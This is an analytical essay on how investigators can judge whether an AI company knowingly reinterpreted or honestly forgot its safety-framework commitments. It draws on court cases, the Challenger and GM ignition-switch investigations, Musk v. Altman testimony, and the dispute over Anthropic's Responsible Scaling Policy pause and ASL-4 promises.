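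An investigator can learn more from the order in which staff discussed things. Staff who started with the launch date and only then worked out what the clause meant were at least exposed to the bias that Babcock and Loewenstein found in bargainers who already knew which side they were on. A message such as "I know this isn't what they meant" is direct evidence that the writer knew the reading departed from the original intent. If the records never mention cost, either nobody was thinking about it or people were careful to discuss it in person.

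### What the staff believed at the time

In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu Inc.* (2023), the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the kind of defence a company might use when its internal records are damaging. In such a defence, the company's lawyers argue that the wording was ambiguous, that a reasonable person could read it the company's way, and that what anyone privately believed is irrelevant.

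The case concerned two pharmacy chains, SuperValu and Safeway. Medicare and Medicaid, two public health insurance programmes, often cap what they pay for a drug at the pharmacy's "usual and customary" charge to the public. The plaintiffs alleged that the chains ran discount programmes for years while reporting their higher retail prices. They also presented evidence that the companies believed the discounted prices were the usual and customary ones and tried to hide them from regulators.

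The False Claims Act imposes liability on anyone who "knowingly" submits a false claim to the government. A lower court had held that the chains could not have acted knowingly if their conduct fitted an objectively reasonable reading of the phrase, even if they had not believed that reading themselves. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that whether a defendant acted knowingly depends on what it believed when it submitted the claim. The phrase might be ambiguous on its face, but the chains could have learned its correct meaning. Their own beliefs still mattered even if other people might have made an honest mistake. The Court did not decide whether the chains had acted knowingly, and sent the cases back.

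Under the act, a defendant acts knowingly if it is aware that the claim is false, if it sees a substantial risk that the claim is false and intentionally avoids checking, or if it is conscious of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and goes ahead anyway. The manager who would have put the odds near even on what the drafter would say, and who chose the cheaper option without asking, didn't quite know but could well be reckless in the Court's sense. Someone whose forgetting was motivated sees no substantial risk of being wrong, so the standard would seem to clear them.

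The decision governs claims for government money, but its reasoning also applies to safety frameworks. If lawyers construct a respectable reading a month after a release, their memo is evidence about the text and may help show that the reading was faithful, but it is almost no evidence of what the people who approved the release were thinking. SB 53's exemption also depends on good faith, so a reading that nobody held at the time may not protect a company in California either.

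### When records are missing

An investigator who finds no incriminating message learns something only if the search would probably have found one that existed. Suppose that staff who knowingly reinterpreted a clause to avoid its stricter meaning would write a message acknowledging that meaning 70% of the time, and that staff who had forgotten it would write something that looks like such a message 5% of the time. These figures, like the earlier ones, are invented. Finding such a message is then 14 times as likely if the staff knew the stricter meaning (70 ÷ 5). This ratio doesn't depend on how thorough the search was, provided the search was equally likely to find the message in both cases.

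The thoroughness of the search matters a great deal when the investigator finds nothing. If the search would catch such a message 90% of the time, the chance of finding none is:

staff knew: 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.37

staff had forgotten: 1 − 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.955

An empty search is then about 2.6 times as likely if the staff had forgotten, which modestly supports innocence. If the search would catch the message only 10% of the time, the probability of an empty search is 0.995 if the staff had forgotten and 0.93 if they had not. The ratio is then only 1.07, so the empty search is nearly worthless as evidence. It is weaker still when the company chooses what to hand over, because the company can hold back the messages that matter. The few dozen redacted messages that OpenAI gave the California Attorney General could therefore incriminate the company but could hardly clear it.

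Sometimes a company no longer has records that once existed. In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers electronic records that a party should have preserved for a lawsuit but lost because it failed to take reasonable steps, and that cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". Harsher measures require a finding that the party "acted with the intent to deprive" its opponent of the information. The judge may then presume that the lost records were unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must do so, or decide the case against that party outright. The blog e-Discovery Team reproduces the rule with the drafting committee's commentary.

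The rule took its present form in December 2015. Before then, appeals courts disagreed about whether carelessness could be enough for the presumption. *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal Judicature, lists the First, Second, Sixth and Ninth Circuits among those that thought it could. The amendment covers only electronic records, so physical evidence, such as a notebook, remains under the older law. The harsher measures now require what Allman (2024) calls "specific intent".

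Likelihood ratios explain why accidental and deliberate losses of messages should be treated differently. A server is about equally likely to fail whether the messages on it are helpful or harmful to their owner. Someone who deletes messages to keep them from an opponent usually expects them to hurt their own case, so deliberate deletion is more likely when the messages are harmful. A court has to decide whether there was intent, but an investigator can weigh evidence of intent by degree. If a company saved its finance team's chats indefinitely but deleted its safety team's after a month, that would fall well short of proving intent but would deserve some weight.

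Under Rule 37(e), the duty to preserve records begins only when a party should anticipate litigation. A company that has no reason to expect a lawsuit and deletes all its chats after thirty days breaks no duty under the rule, even if those chats were the only record of why it chose a looser reading of its safety framework.

### Challenger and the meaning of a waiver

The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years studying internal records on the Challenger disaster. The space shuttle broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its seven crew members, because rubber O-rings in a booster rocket failed to seal a joint on an unusually cold morning. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching in the cold, but Thiokol's managers reversed the advice after NASA officials challenged it. NASA had also known for years that hot gas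 was damaging the O-rings. Many people concluded that managers under pressure to keep to a schedule had knowingly broken safety rules. Vaughan began with much the same suspicion but rejected it in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996).

In July 1985, after serious O-ring damage on an earlier flight, Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, placed a formal "launch constraint" on the shuttle. He then waived it for the flights that followed, including Challenger's. Vaughan found that NASA's rules provided for such waivers and that Mulloy had followed those rules, although repeated waivers can look to an outsider like ignoring the constraint. Someone investigating an AI company could make the same mistake with words like "exception" or "override", which may refer to ordinary steps in the company's process.

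Vaughan found another explanation by reading the flight reviews in date order. When a shuttle came back with unexpected damage, engineers analysed it, concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety, and presented that conclusion before later flights. Each acceptance made the next one easier to justify. Engineers who opposed the launch the evening before had taken part in these judgments. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance, meaning that people come to treat as normal what they would have considered a warning by their earlier standards.

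This is a strong argument against knowing violation, because people who think a joint is unsafe don't usually spend years explaining to colleagues, with data, why it is safe enough.

Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial accidents, disagreed with Vaughan. In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, he argued that power explained the decision better than culture did, because managers had used their authority to override engineers. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had refused to sign the launch recommendation, and his memoir *Truth, Lies, and O-Rings* (2009) is also harder on the managers than Vaughan was. Contractors normally had to show that a launch was safe, but McDonald thought NASA's managers wanted proof that evening that this one was unsafe.

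These replies are stronger against Vaughan's account of the last evening than against her account of the preceding years, which are extensively documented. Much that evening depended on the tone of a conference call and on what Thiokol's people said to each other while off the line, so anyone reconstructing it has to rely heavily on testimony.

The flight reviews can show that engineers sincerely believed the joint was safe enough. Perrow's objection also raises the question of whether they would have believed it without a launch schedule to meet. Even excellent records rarely settle that question, because sincere people seldom write down what caused their beliefs. Vaughan's evidence is therefore better at ruling out knowing reinterpretation than at distinguishing an honest drift in standards from a motivated one.

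### A signature that an engineer did not remember

At General Motors (GM), investigators had an order signed by an engineer, Raymond DeGiorgio, who said he couldn't remember signing it. He was responsible for an ignition switch that turned so easily that a knock could shut off the engine and disable the airbags. GM had linked 13 deaths to the switch when Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, reported to its board in 2014. Valukas told the Senate Commerce Committee that a single engineer had approved the switch although it was far below GM's specification. His report found "no question" that DeGiorgio knew this, according to Automotive News Europe's *Blame for switch from hell falls heavily on one GM engineer* (2014). DeGiorgio had called the part the "switch from hell" in a 2002 email.

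In 2006 DeGiorgio approved a better switch but did not give it a new part number, which hid the change from colleagues investigating crashes. One of them noticed that the airbag problems stopped after the 2007 model year and wondered whether someone had changed the switch. When asked in 2009, DeGiorgio said it had not changed. A timeline in the papers of the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) dates GM's validation of the new parts to April 26, 2006. Delphi, the supplier, did not confirm the change until October 2013.

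Valukas's team reviewed 41 million documents and conducted 350 interviews. Insurance Journal (2014) reported that when the team questioned DeGiorgio in May 2014, he said he could not remember key details, including signing the order. According to International Business Times, he explained that seven years had passed and that the change had been one of several at the time. The team concluded that he had certainly known he was approving a change.

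The signed order is very good evidence of what DeGiorgio knew in 2006. It is much weaker evidence of what he remembered in 2009 or 2014, because engineers sign a lot of forms. But this form approved the repair of a part that had exasperated him for years, and within three years somebody was asking him about exactly that change. It seems unlikely that he forgot it completely, and the unchanged part number looks like concealment, but Fortune (2014) cautions that if he was planning an alibi, "the evidence doesn't show it".

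A manager's name on a 2024 drafting memo for a safety framework shows what the manager knew in 2024. If the manager adopts a looser reading of the framework in 2026, an investigator needs evidence from closer to that decision, such as a message or an access log entry, to show that the manager still remembered the original meaning.

GM's files also held a crash report that could have helped its engineers. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that the files included an electronic copy by 2007, but none of the engineers investigating the switches said they had seen it before 2014. A company can have a document in its files without the employees who need it having seen it.

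The Valukas report drew on a search of 41 million documents but still had gaps. In November 2014, Insurance Journal (2014) reported that it omitted emails about getting a better switch into production. Valukas replied that the emails did not change his conclusions. *CAS Letter to GM Investigator Anton Valukas re* (2014), from the Center for Auto Safety, had already complained that the report left out material showing that top management regarded stalling as a safety defect. The center, a consumer advocacy group, called the report in effect a corporate defence against criminal charges. Valukas did describe failures throughout the company, and he rightly checked employees' accounts against documents and other witnesses. But the report was written for GM's board, and readers still had to trust its selection of documents.

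### What Altman said the lawyers had decided

The spring 2026 trial in *Musk v. Altman* gave the public a rare look at a disputed exemption from an AI company's safety rule. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused the company of abandoning its charitable purpose. Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, testified in a video deposition that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told her a new model did not need to go through OpenAI's deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. She said Altman had told her the legal department made that determination.

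*Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that Murati said "No" when asked whether Altman was telling the truth. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as general counsel in 2021, and found that his account did not match Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board. *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* identifies the model as GPT-4 Turbo, citing the New Yorker.

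Altman rejected testimony that depicted him as dishonest and told the jury he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). Under cross-examination, he conceded that he had occasionally lied. He also doubted that a lack of candour was the full reason OpenAI's board fired him in November 2023 (Daily Journal, 2026, *Musk lawyer presses Altman on honesty in OpenAI trial testimony*). These answers were general, and neither report includes his version of the conversation about the lawyers.

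The verdict in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI doesn't show whether Altman misled Murati, because the jurors did not have to decide that. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge dismissed the case.

It remains unclear what Kwon told Altman. Murati's "No" appears to be based on comparing what the two men told her, not on hearing them talk to each other. Kwon might have said that a variant of an existing model would probably not need a fresh review, and Altman might have passed this on as a firm decision. Depending on what Altman believed, that would be careless, self-serving or dishonest. Kwon might also have said nothing like this, or told Altman and Murati different things. It is also unclear whether the rule covered this model.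 If it didn't, Altman was right about the rule even if he was wrong about what the lawyers had said. A dated message from Kwon to Altman, together with the board's written terms, would settle most of this. Murati sent the model for review anyway, so no looser reading of the rule took effect.

Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, testified that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the deployment safety board had evaluated it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Campbell did not think the model posed a huge risk but wanted OpenAI to set strong precedents. Her testimony bears indirectly on whether safety rules were forgotten or reinterpreted, because it shows that at least one person working on safety thought the review should come first.

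The newsletter summary *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* reports that Altman told OpenAI's directors that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one. Good records can resolve a dispute like that quickly by showing which approvals the committee logged. If the account is accurate, it makes an innocent mix-up about the lawyers somewhat less likely, but it doesn't show what the review rule required.

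Murati's credibility is helped by a document dated September 30, 2022, in which she set out complaints about Altman's management. She apparently shared them with him, long before the trial. But Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, thinks that the documents mostly confuse her story. After the board fired Altman, Murati texted him that she hoped Microsoft's chief executive could help undo it, and she was the first to sign the employees' letter of protest. Her support for his return seems a weak reason to doubt her about the lawyers. She testified that OpenAI was at risk of falling apart, and someone can want a chief executive back for that reason without trusting everything he says.

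News reports of testimony also need checking. Bensinger and Babu (2026) reported for Reuters that Murati accused Altman of "creating chaos", while Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) attached the same words to Musk. Murati's 2022 complaints to Altman also mention "chaos and churn", so Reuters is probably right, but only the deposition can confirm this.

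### Who can see the records now

Most of the records described here became public because of a disaster or a lawsuit, often years after the decisions they concerned. Employees can see some of them earlier, and SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers or violations. In autumn 2026, two AI companies also gave outside evaluators access.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models. Each works within an agreed scope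 and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Comparing these evaluators to bank examiners overstates their access, because bank examiners have legal powers to demand records, while these evaluators depend on the companies' agreement. Ordinary employees usually can't read executives' private messages or legal advice, where evidence of knowing reinterpretation is most likely to be. An assessor whose agreed scope is testing models may also have no reason to read the drafting notes.

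Still, evaluators inside a company, unlike a court reviewing the case years later, can ask staff what a clause means before anyone knows whether the answer will be inconvenient, and they can keep a dated copy of the reply.

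## What drafters remember and how the company explains its reading

When nobody kept a dated record of what a clause meant, an investigator has to ask the people who wrote it. By then they usually know which answer would suit the company. The company has probably also given reasons for its reading, and the investigator has to work out whether it acted on those reasons or thought of them later.

### The dispute over Anthropic's promise to pause

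Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels for dangerous germs. Claude 2, the company's model at the time, was at ASL-2. Anthropic committed in bold type "to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build more capable models outpaced its ability to comply with the safety procedures for their level.

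Version 3.0 dropped this commitment in February 2026. Anthropic made the change openly, so nobody had to detect it, but it started an argument about whether the company was breaking a promise to stop regardless of what its rivals did, or had only ever published its current plans and was now revising them.

Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic and pushed for the change, is closer to the first view. In 2023 he worked with METR to develop and pitch the idea of such policies. He says they were meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards, since falling short of a published standard is embarrassing. They were also meant to test practices that regulators could later require, and to help people agree on which AI capabilities are dangerous. He says a long voluntary pause was never a core goal. METR's first article on the idea suggested an escape clause that would let a careful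 company carry on if careless rivals were rushing ahead, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. Karnofsky does wish Anthropic's first version had given less of an impression of a unilateral commitment.

Other people remember Anthropic's employees describing something much firmer. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a critical newsletter article, collects several of these accounts. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens. Some also told him they were ready to pause if they couldn't protect their models from state-backed hackers.

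When someone complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied in writing. He quoted the bold sentence, called the conditions "very clear", and added that he was disappointed by such "exceedingly lazy takes". Hubinger now says he was explaining where the lines were, not claiming that Anthropic would never move them.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to announce the change before it needed it, and says that essentially nobody wants the company to pause merely because it once said it would. But he argues that people relied on the promise, and that a company whose commitment depends on what others do should say so. As a precedent, he points to the many people who came away from conversations with Anthropic's staff believing that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. Ruben Bloom says employees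 told him so in 2022. The company later did push the frontier, and critics were told it had never promised not to. Little of the earlier assurance was in writing, so outsiders can't settle who is right, and even Habryka calls the public evidence ambiguous.

### What each witness can establish

Karnofsky is a good witness to what he and METR wanted, but a weaker one to what Anthropic's drafters meant. He did not work at Anthropic when they wrote the policy, and a company can write a stricter rule than the people who suggested the idea had in mind. He also has reasons to prefer an account in which Anthropic broke no promise, because he works there now and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei.

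Karnofsky's account matches what he wrote before the dispute, which counts in his favour. His earlier articles presented such policies mainly as a route to regulation, and at least one discussed escape clauses. Habryka agrees that Karnofsky had long described the policy as a weaker kind of commitment than other employees did. Because Habryka disagrees with him about the policy, this is stronger evidence than a colleague's support would be.

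Habryka's testimony is hearsay when used to show what the policy meant. He has to remember correctly what the employees told him, and they have to have been right. He is fairly likely to remember correctly because he had so many of these conversations. He was asking because he already suspected Anthropic of going back on its word, which gave him reason to listen closely but may also have led him to hear what he expected, and he is the only listener in all these conversations whose account is used here. As for whether the employees were right, he says they had drafted the policy. If so, he is reporting what drafters said about their own text while it was in force, which is much better evidence than ordinary office talk.

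Karnofsky replies that he has seen few specifics about who promised what and can't recall hearing such promises himself. This is only weak evidence against Habryka, since employees who knew Karnofsky's views had little reason to tell him the policy would bind the company.

Anyone can still read Hubinger's comment, so checking it doesn't depend on memory. His later explanation of it could be true, since a company can draw a clear line and keep the right to move it. But Mowshowitz reports that Hubinger also predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would at some point force Anthropic to pause. Someone who expected the company to rewrite the rule as soon as it became burdensome would not have predicted that. A forecast like this is some of the best evidence of what a person believed, because they made it before knowing how things would turn out.

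Memories of one's own foresight are much less reliable. After the change, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that advanced AI could kill everyone, wrote that he had never believed in the policy at all, and asked people to notice that he had been right to call it empty. One reader looked for an earlier statement in which he had called it empty, found none, and suggested that this was hindsight rather than prediction. Someone else answered that Yudkowsky had loudly made such predictions in 2024, while talking with Anthropic staff in a room of about thirty people, and that two or three of them could confirm it. The first reader agreed that this would help, but expected ten witnesses to a two-year-old conversation to recall ten slightly different versions of it.

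That reader also made the sensible point that we can take people's word for what they privately thought, but should ask for more evidence if they want credit as forecasters. The same applies to drafters. "I never saw it as binding" may accurately report what one drafter thought in 2023, but if the company wants the public to accept it as what the policy meant, it should produce a dated record.

### What the original commitment required

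The two sides disagree less than they seem to once we separate what the policy required while in force from how easily Anthropic could change it.

The documents favour the stricter reading of what the policy required. The bold sentence makes no exception for what rivals do. A footnote warns against a "race to the bottom" and rejects the idea that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would make one from Anthropic's acceptable. Anthropic also wrote that it expected its ASL-3 commitments to be "difficult, binding constraints". Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written for the British government, describes the policy as a set of protocols the company was "unilaterally adopting" and calls the commitment to pause perhaps its most notable aspect. In the October 2024 version, the company did reserve the right to lower its safeguards because of a rival, but only if the rival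 had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, and if Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small.

The documents support Karnofsky on how easily Anthropic could change the policy. The company said in the opening paragraph that the framework would "evolve over time", and set out a formal process for revising it. *RSPs are pauses done right*, an early essay in defence of such policies, shows how someone could hold both views. It describes these policies as commitments to stop scaling until a company meets particular safety targets, with the expectation that governments will turn them into hard regulation before the most difficult targets matter.

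No document settles how reluctant Anthropic would be to use its power to amend. The conversations Habryka remembers matter most here, because a listener who hears a commitment compared to being tied to a mast will assume that nobody intends to loosen it under pressure. It seems likely that some drafters did mean it that way and that others, like Karnofsky outside the company, saw a first attempt that would change a great deal. Karnofsky says that people tell different stories about what changed because they understood the original goals differently.

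### How to question drafters

The people in this dispute gave their accounts in public, after reading each other's. An investigator can do better by interviewing the drafters separately, including those who have left the company, before they have discussed their recollections with each other.

Agreement among drafters is stronger evidence when they remember the clause independently. Suppose each drafter has a 70% chance of remembering its meaning correctly and a 30% chance of remembering the opposite. If three of them independently remember the stricter meaning, the likelihood ratio in its favour is (0.7 ÷ 0.3)³, or about 12.7. If they talked it over first and adopted the memory of whoever sounded surest, the ratio is no higher than for one person, about 2.3. Real drafters fall somewhere in between, because they have probably discussed the policy with each other for years.

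The investigator should also ask about a concrete case rather than "Was the commitment binding?", which invites each drafter to defend a position and uses a word that people understand differently. For example, if a rival had released an equally capable model without safeguards, and Anthropic could not yet meet its own security standard, would the policy have required Anthropic to stop training? The investigator should ask similar questions about several other clauses, so that the drafters can't easily tell which one is in dispute. The investigator should show them the old drafts and emails only after they have answered, and note what each person changes. A drafter who admits to having forgotten something and been wrong is a more credible witness on everything else.

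Answers that go against a witness's interest should count for more. Suppose one of the drafters still owns shares in the company. If the drafters meant the clause loosely, this witness will say so 90% of the time. If they meant it strictly, the witness will still say "loosely" 50% of the time, through convenient memory or loyalty. The answer "loosely" then multiplies the odds of the looser meaning by only 1.8 (90 ÷ 50), while "strictly" multiplies the odds of the stricter meaning by 5 (50 ÷ 10). A former employee with a grievance has the opposite interest, so "loosely" should count for more from that witness.

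If careful, separate interviews produce a real split, the investigator should accept that the drafters may never have agreed.

### Readers who don't know which answer is convenient

To set up the blind reading suggested earlier, an investigator could remove the company's name from the policy, give it to, say, forty people with the relevant technical background, and ask them how it applies to a described case. The description should not show which answer saves money.

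One way to check that this has worked is to vary the case for the "independent reviewers" clause. Half the readers could get a version that mentions in passing that outside reviewers are expensive, and the other half a version in which the internal team is the expensive one. If both groups answer alike, cost isn't affecting them. If they differ, the gap roughly measures how far convenience alone can move an honest reader, which helps in judging the staff. Babcock and Loewenstein found the same bias in bargainers.

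The readers need the whole document. In 2023 somebody noticed that a sentence in bold in Anthropic's policy said "and/or", so the company could arguably comply by delaying a release while it kept scaling internally. The same policy rules out that interpretation, because in it Anthropic separately committed to pause training before a model's capabilities outstripped the measures for containing it. A reader with only the sentence in bold might well have accepted the interpretation.

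Nobody seems to have run such a test on the pause commitment, and by now it would be hard to find informed people who haven't heard about the dispute. The nearest substitute is the judgment of specialists without an obvious stake. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a blog post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund describe the old policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic couldn't put the required protections in place before the next level. They knew about the change when they wrote this, so they weren't blind readers, but I would expect blind readers to agree.

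Blind readings show what a clause conveys, which is not always what its drafters meant. If the drafters remember a strict meaning but most blind readers find a loose one, the drafters wrote the clause badly, and later staff could have misread it innocently. If the drafters remember a loose meaning but readers find a strict one, the company's reading may be faithful to the drafters' intent, but the public had good reason to expect the stricter rule. If the company's looser reading matches neither what the drafters remember nor what blind readers find, the company needs to justify it.

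### Reasons that do not fit the record

American courts have long judged official explanations, because government agencies must give reasons for what they do. Companies usually owe the public no reasons, but the courts' tests are useful when a company does explain itself.

In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the US Supreme Court considered a plan to ask everyone in the 2020 census whether they were citizens. Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, said the Justice Department had requested the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. But the records showed that Ross had started working towards the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he was thinking about voting rights. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". The director tried and failed to get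 a request from the Department of Homeland Security and from the immigration courts' office. Commerce staff approached the Justice Department's civil rights lawyers only after that, and then helped to write the request that Ross said he was answering.

The Court concluded, by five votes to four, that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the decision back. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that an official may start with a preference and then look for support, and that a court may not reject a stated reason merely because there were unstated ones too. The Court ruled against Ross because the only reason he gave could not explain what he had done. It also thought that asking about citizenship could be reasonable.

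One way to test a company's explanation is to check whether it had the reason before it adopted the reading. Suppose a company says it used an internal team as its "independent reviewers" because outsiders might leak secrets. If its messages show that managers chose the team to meet a launch date and asked the security department for a supporting memo a week later, the reason is contrived. That is strong evidence that the reading wasn't sincere, but the reading could still be right, because the drafters may have meant an internal team all along.

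A company that admits an embarrassing reason is harder to accuse of inventing it. In defending version 3.0, Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching its next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the expected protections ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or making a comparable sacrifice, and he did not think slowing down in this way was a good idea. His account shows plainly how convenient the change was for the company. A reader can think the decision was wrong and still accept that this was a real reason for it.

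Anthropic's employees emphasised different reasons. Karnofsky stressed flaws in the policy's design and said the poor prospects for regulation were not new. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Sam Bowman, also at Anthropic, said the company had misjudged what the political environment would be like by now. I don't find this suspicious, because the reasons are compatible and people who speak for themselves rarely rank reasons identically. I would find it suspicious if one spokesperson had given the second reason only after the first had failed.

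### Admitting that a position has changed

In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009), the Supreme Court held, again by five to four, that the Federal Communications Commission had adequately explained a change in its policy on swearing. The commission, which regulates American broadcasting, had for years tolerated isolated swear words on live television. It then decided that even one could be indecent, and applied the new policy to two awards shows that Fox had broadcast.

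The Court's standard is fairly easy to meet. An agency has to "display awareness that it is changing position" and give good reasons for the new policy, but it doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It can't ignore rules that are still on its books. It must give a more detailed justification if the new policy contradicts facts it relied on before, or if people have come to rely heavily on the old one.

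A company that meets this standard would write something like "until now we have hired outside reviewers under this clause, and from today we will use an internal team, for these reasons". Writing that takes little effort, and the public would learn almost everything it needs to know from it. A company that is unwilling to write it and insists that nothing has changed invites suspicion.

Version 3.0 clearly passes the awareness test. Whether Anthropic owed more than the ordinary justification depends on how much people had relied on the pause commitment. Critics say that some of them chose careers because of it. Karnofsky thinks there is probably some truth in this but is surprised by how few concrete examples he has seen. People who changed jobs because of the policy could help answer this factual question by saying so.

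The Fox standard is less useful for telling forgetfulness from evasion. A company that has forgotten the old meaning can't display awareness of departing from it, so it will say that nothing has changed, just as a deceptive company would. To distinguish them, someone has to tell the company what the clause was for.

### The reminder test

A good reminder includes the drafters' reason as well as their conclusion. "Reviewers must come from outside because an executive can put pressure on anyone whose salary the company pays" is harder to dismiss than "reviewers must come from outside". The reminder should go to the people who decide, with a dated document attached, and early enough for them to act on it.

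A forgetful company should then correct its reading or amend the rule openly, while a motivated one tends to find a new reason for the result it already had. If it learns that the drafters feared pressure from executives, it may reply that its internal team reports to a different vice-president. If someone shows that both vice-presidents answer to the same chief executive, it may switch to arguing that outside reviewers were a security risk.

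A new reason may still be a good one. An investigator can check whether it appears in the company's records from before the reminder, and whether the company acts on it in other cases. If the company says outsiders are too great a security risk to review test results, one would expect it to keep outside contractors away from those results too.

If a company has a good new reason, it is also fair to ask why it doesn't put that reason in an amendment. It may have an honest explanation, such as a slow board. But amendments attract attention, and SB 53 requires a published justification for material ones, so a company that keeps defending its reading may be trying to avoid both.

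The main objection to this test is that a company can forget honestly and then keep the looser reading because it prefers that reading. Its staff may have planned a launch around the internal team for months before anyone finds the drafters' memo. If they then refused to change course, they would look just like people who had known all along.

The objection is right, and it can greatly weaken the test. In the earlier invented example, a company that had knowingly reinterpreted the clause was 5.5 times as likely to refuse as one that had forgotten its meaning (55 ÷ 10). If the looser reading has become so valuable that 40% of forgetful companies would refuse, instead of 10%, the ratio falls to about 1.4 (55 ÷ 40). The test therefore works best soon after a company adopts a reading, while it would still lose little by giving it up.

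Once the staff have been reminded of the clause's original meaning, they are knowingly reinterpreting it if they keep the looser reading without showing that the memo is mistaken, whatever they knew before. Somebody who only wants to know whether the company can be trusted with its next decision may not need to find out what the staff knew earlier. For those who do, messages from the first day or two after the reminder can still help. People who have forgotten a memo write things like "Did any of us know about this?" to each other, which people who have been avoiding it usually don't.

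A company may also pass the test so easily that the result is weak evidence. When readers found version 3.0 unclear, Anthropic reworded its threshold about AI progress within six weeks and confirmed that it could still pause whenever it thought fit, even if the policy did not require it. This was good practice, but neither clarification seems to have required Anthropic to give anything up.

### Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4

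An early promise about ASL-4, the level after ASL-3, is a harder case. In 2023 Anthropic thought it was too early to define every future level, so it promised to stay one level ahead. Before it first trained an ASL-3 model, it would define the capabilities that called for ASL-4 and the "warning sign evaluations" that would detect them. Anthropic explained in the same document that this would ensure guardrails were always in place for the next model.

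In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The same day, Garrison Lovely reported in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) that the current policy did not publicly define ASL-4. The article included the old text and so served as a reminder of it.

An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how the levels worked. After Lovely published, the company added that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely answered that the original promise had also covered the warning sign evaluations, and that these were still missing. The spokesperson also objected to the suggestion that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, saying that it had a defined process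 in which the board approved changes.

The record only partly supports the first reply. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the revision in question, redefined the levels as sets of safeguards and stopped specifying tests in advance. But it still committed the company to adding thresholds for ASL-4 safeguards, and to assessing any model that passed the ASL-3 thresholds against those new thresholds before deploying it. The list of changes at the end does not mention dropping the promise to stay one level ahead.

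In the change log entry for March 31, 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment. It said that thresholds do not naturally come in discrete groups and that the old approach would add needless complexity. Instead, it would reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Whoever wrote the entry evidently thought the commitment had been in force until then, so the spokesperson named the wrong revision or, at best, gave an incomplete explanation.

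The second reply was more accurate. By May 2025 the policy contained higher thresholds, including one for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme, and Anthropic said it had ruled out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4 protection. Anthropic had largely kept its narrower promise of October 2024, but not the fuller one it made in 2023.

Anthropic's two successive explanations answer different complaints and can both be true, although a motivated company might also be expected to offer one explanation after another. One is that the old promise no longer applied, and the other is that Anthropic had done much of what the promise asked for anyway. The subject also confused people who had every reason to understand it. One employee, defending the company online, cited a threshold as belonging to ASL-4 when the policy attached only ASL-3 security to it. A spokesperson who picked the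 wrong revision may have been confused as well.

The change log shows that the company as a whole had not lost its understanding of the commitment, since somebody there described it correctly while abandoning it. The log also gives a reason for the amendment, as the Fox standard requires, but the company put that reason at the back of a long PDF. On its web page, where most people would look, Anthropic called the March changes "minor updates" and listed the new commitment without mentioning the one it replaced. Whether the change looks like an open amendment or a silent revision therefore depends on which of the two someone reads.

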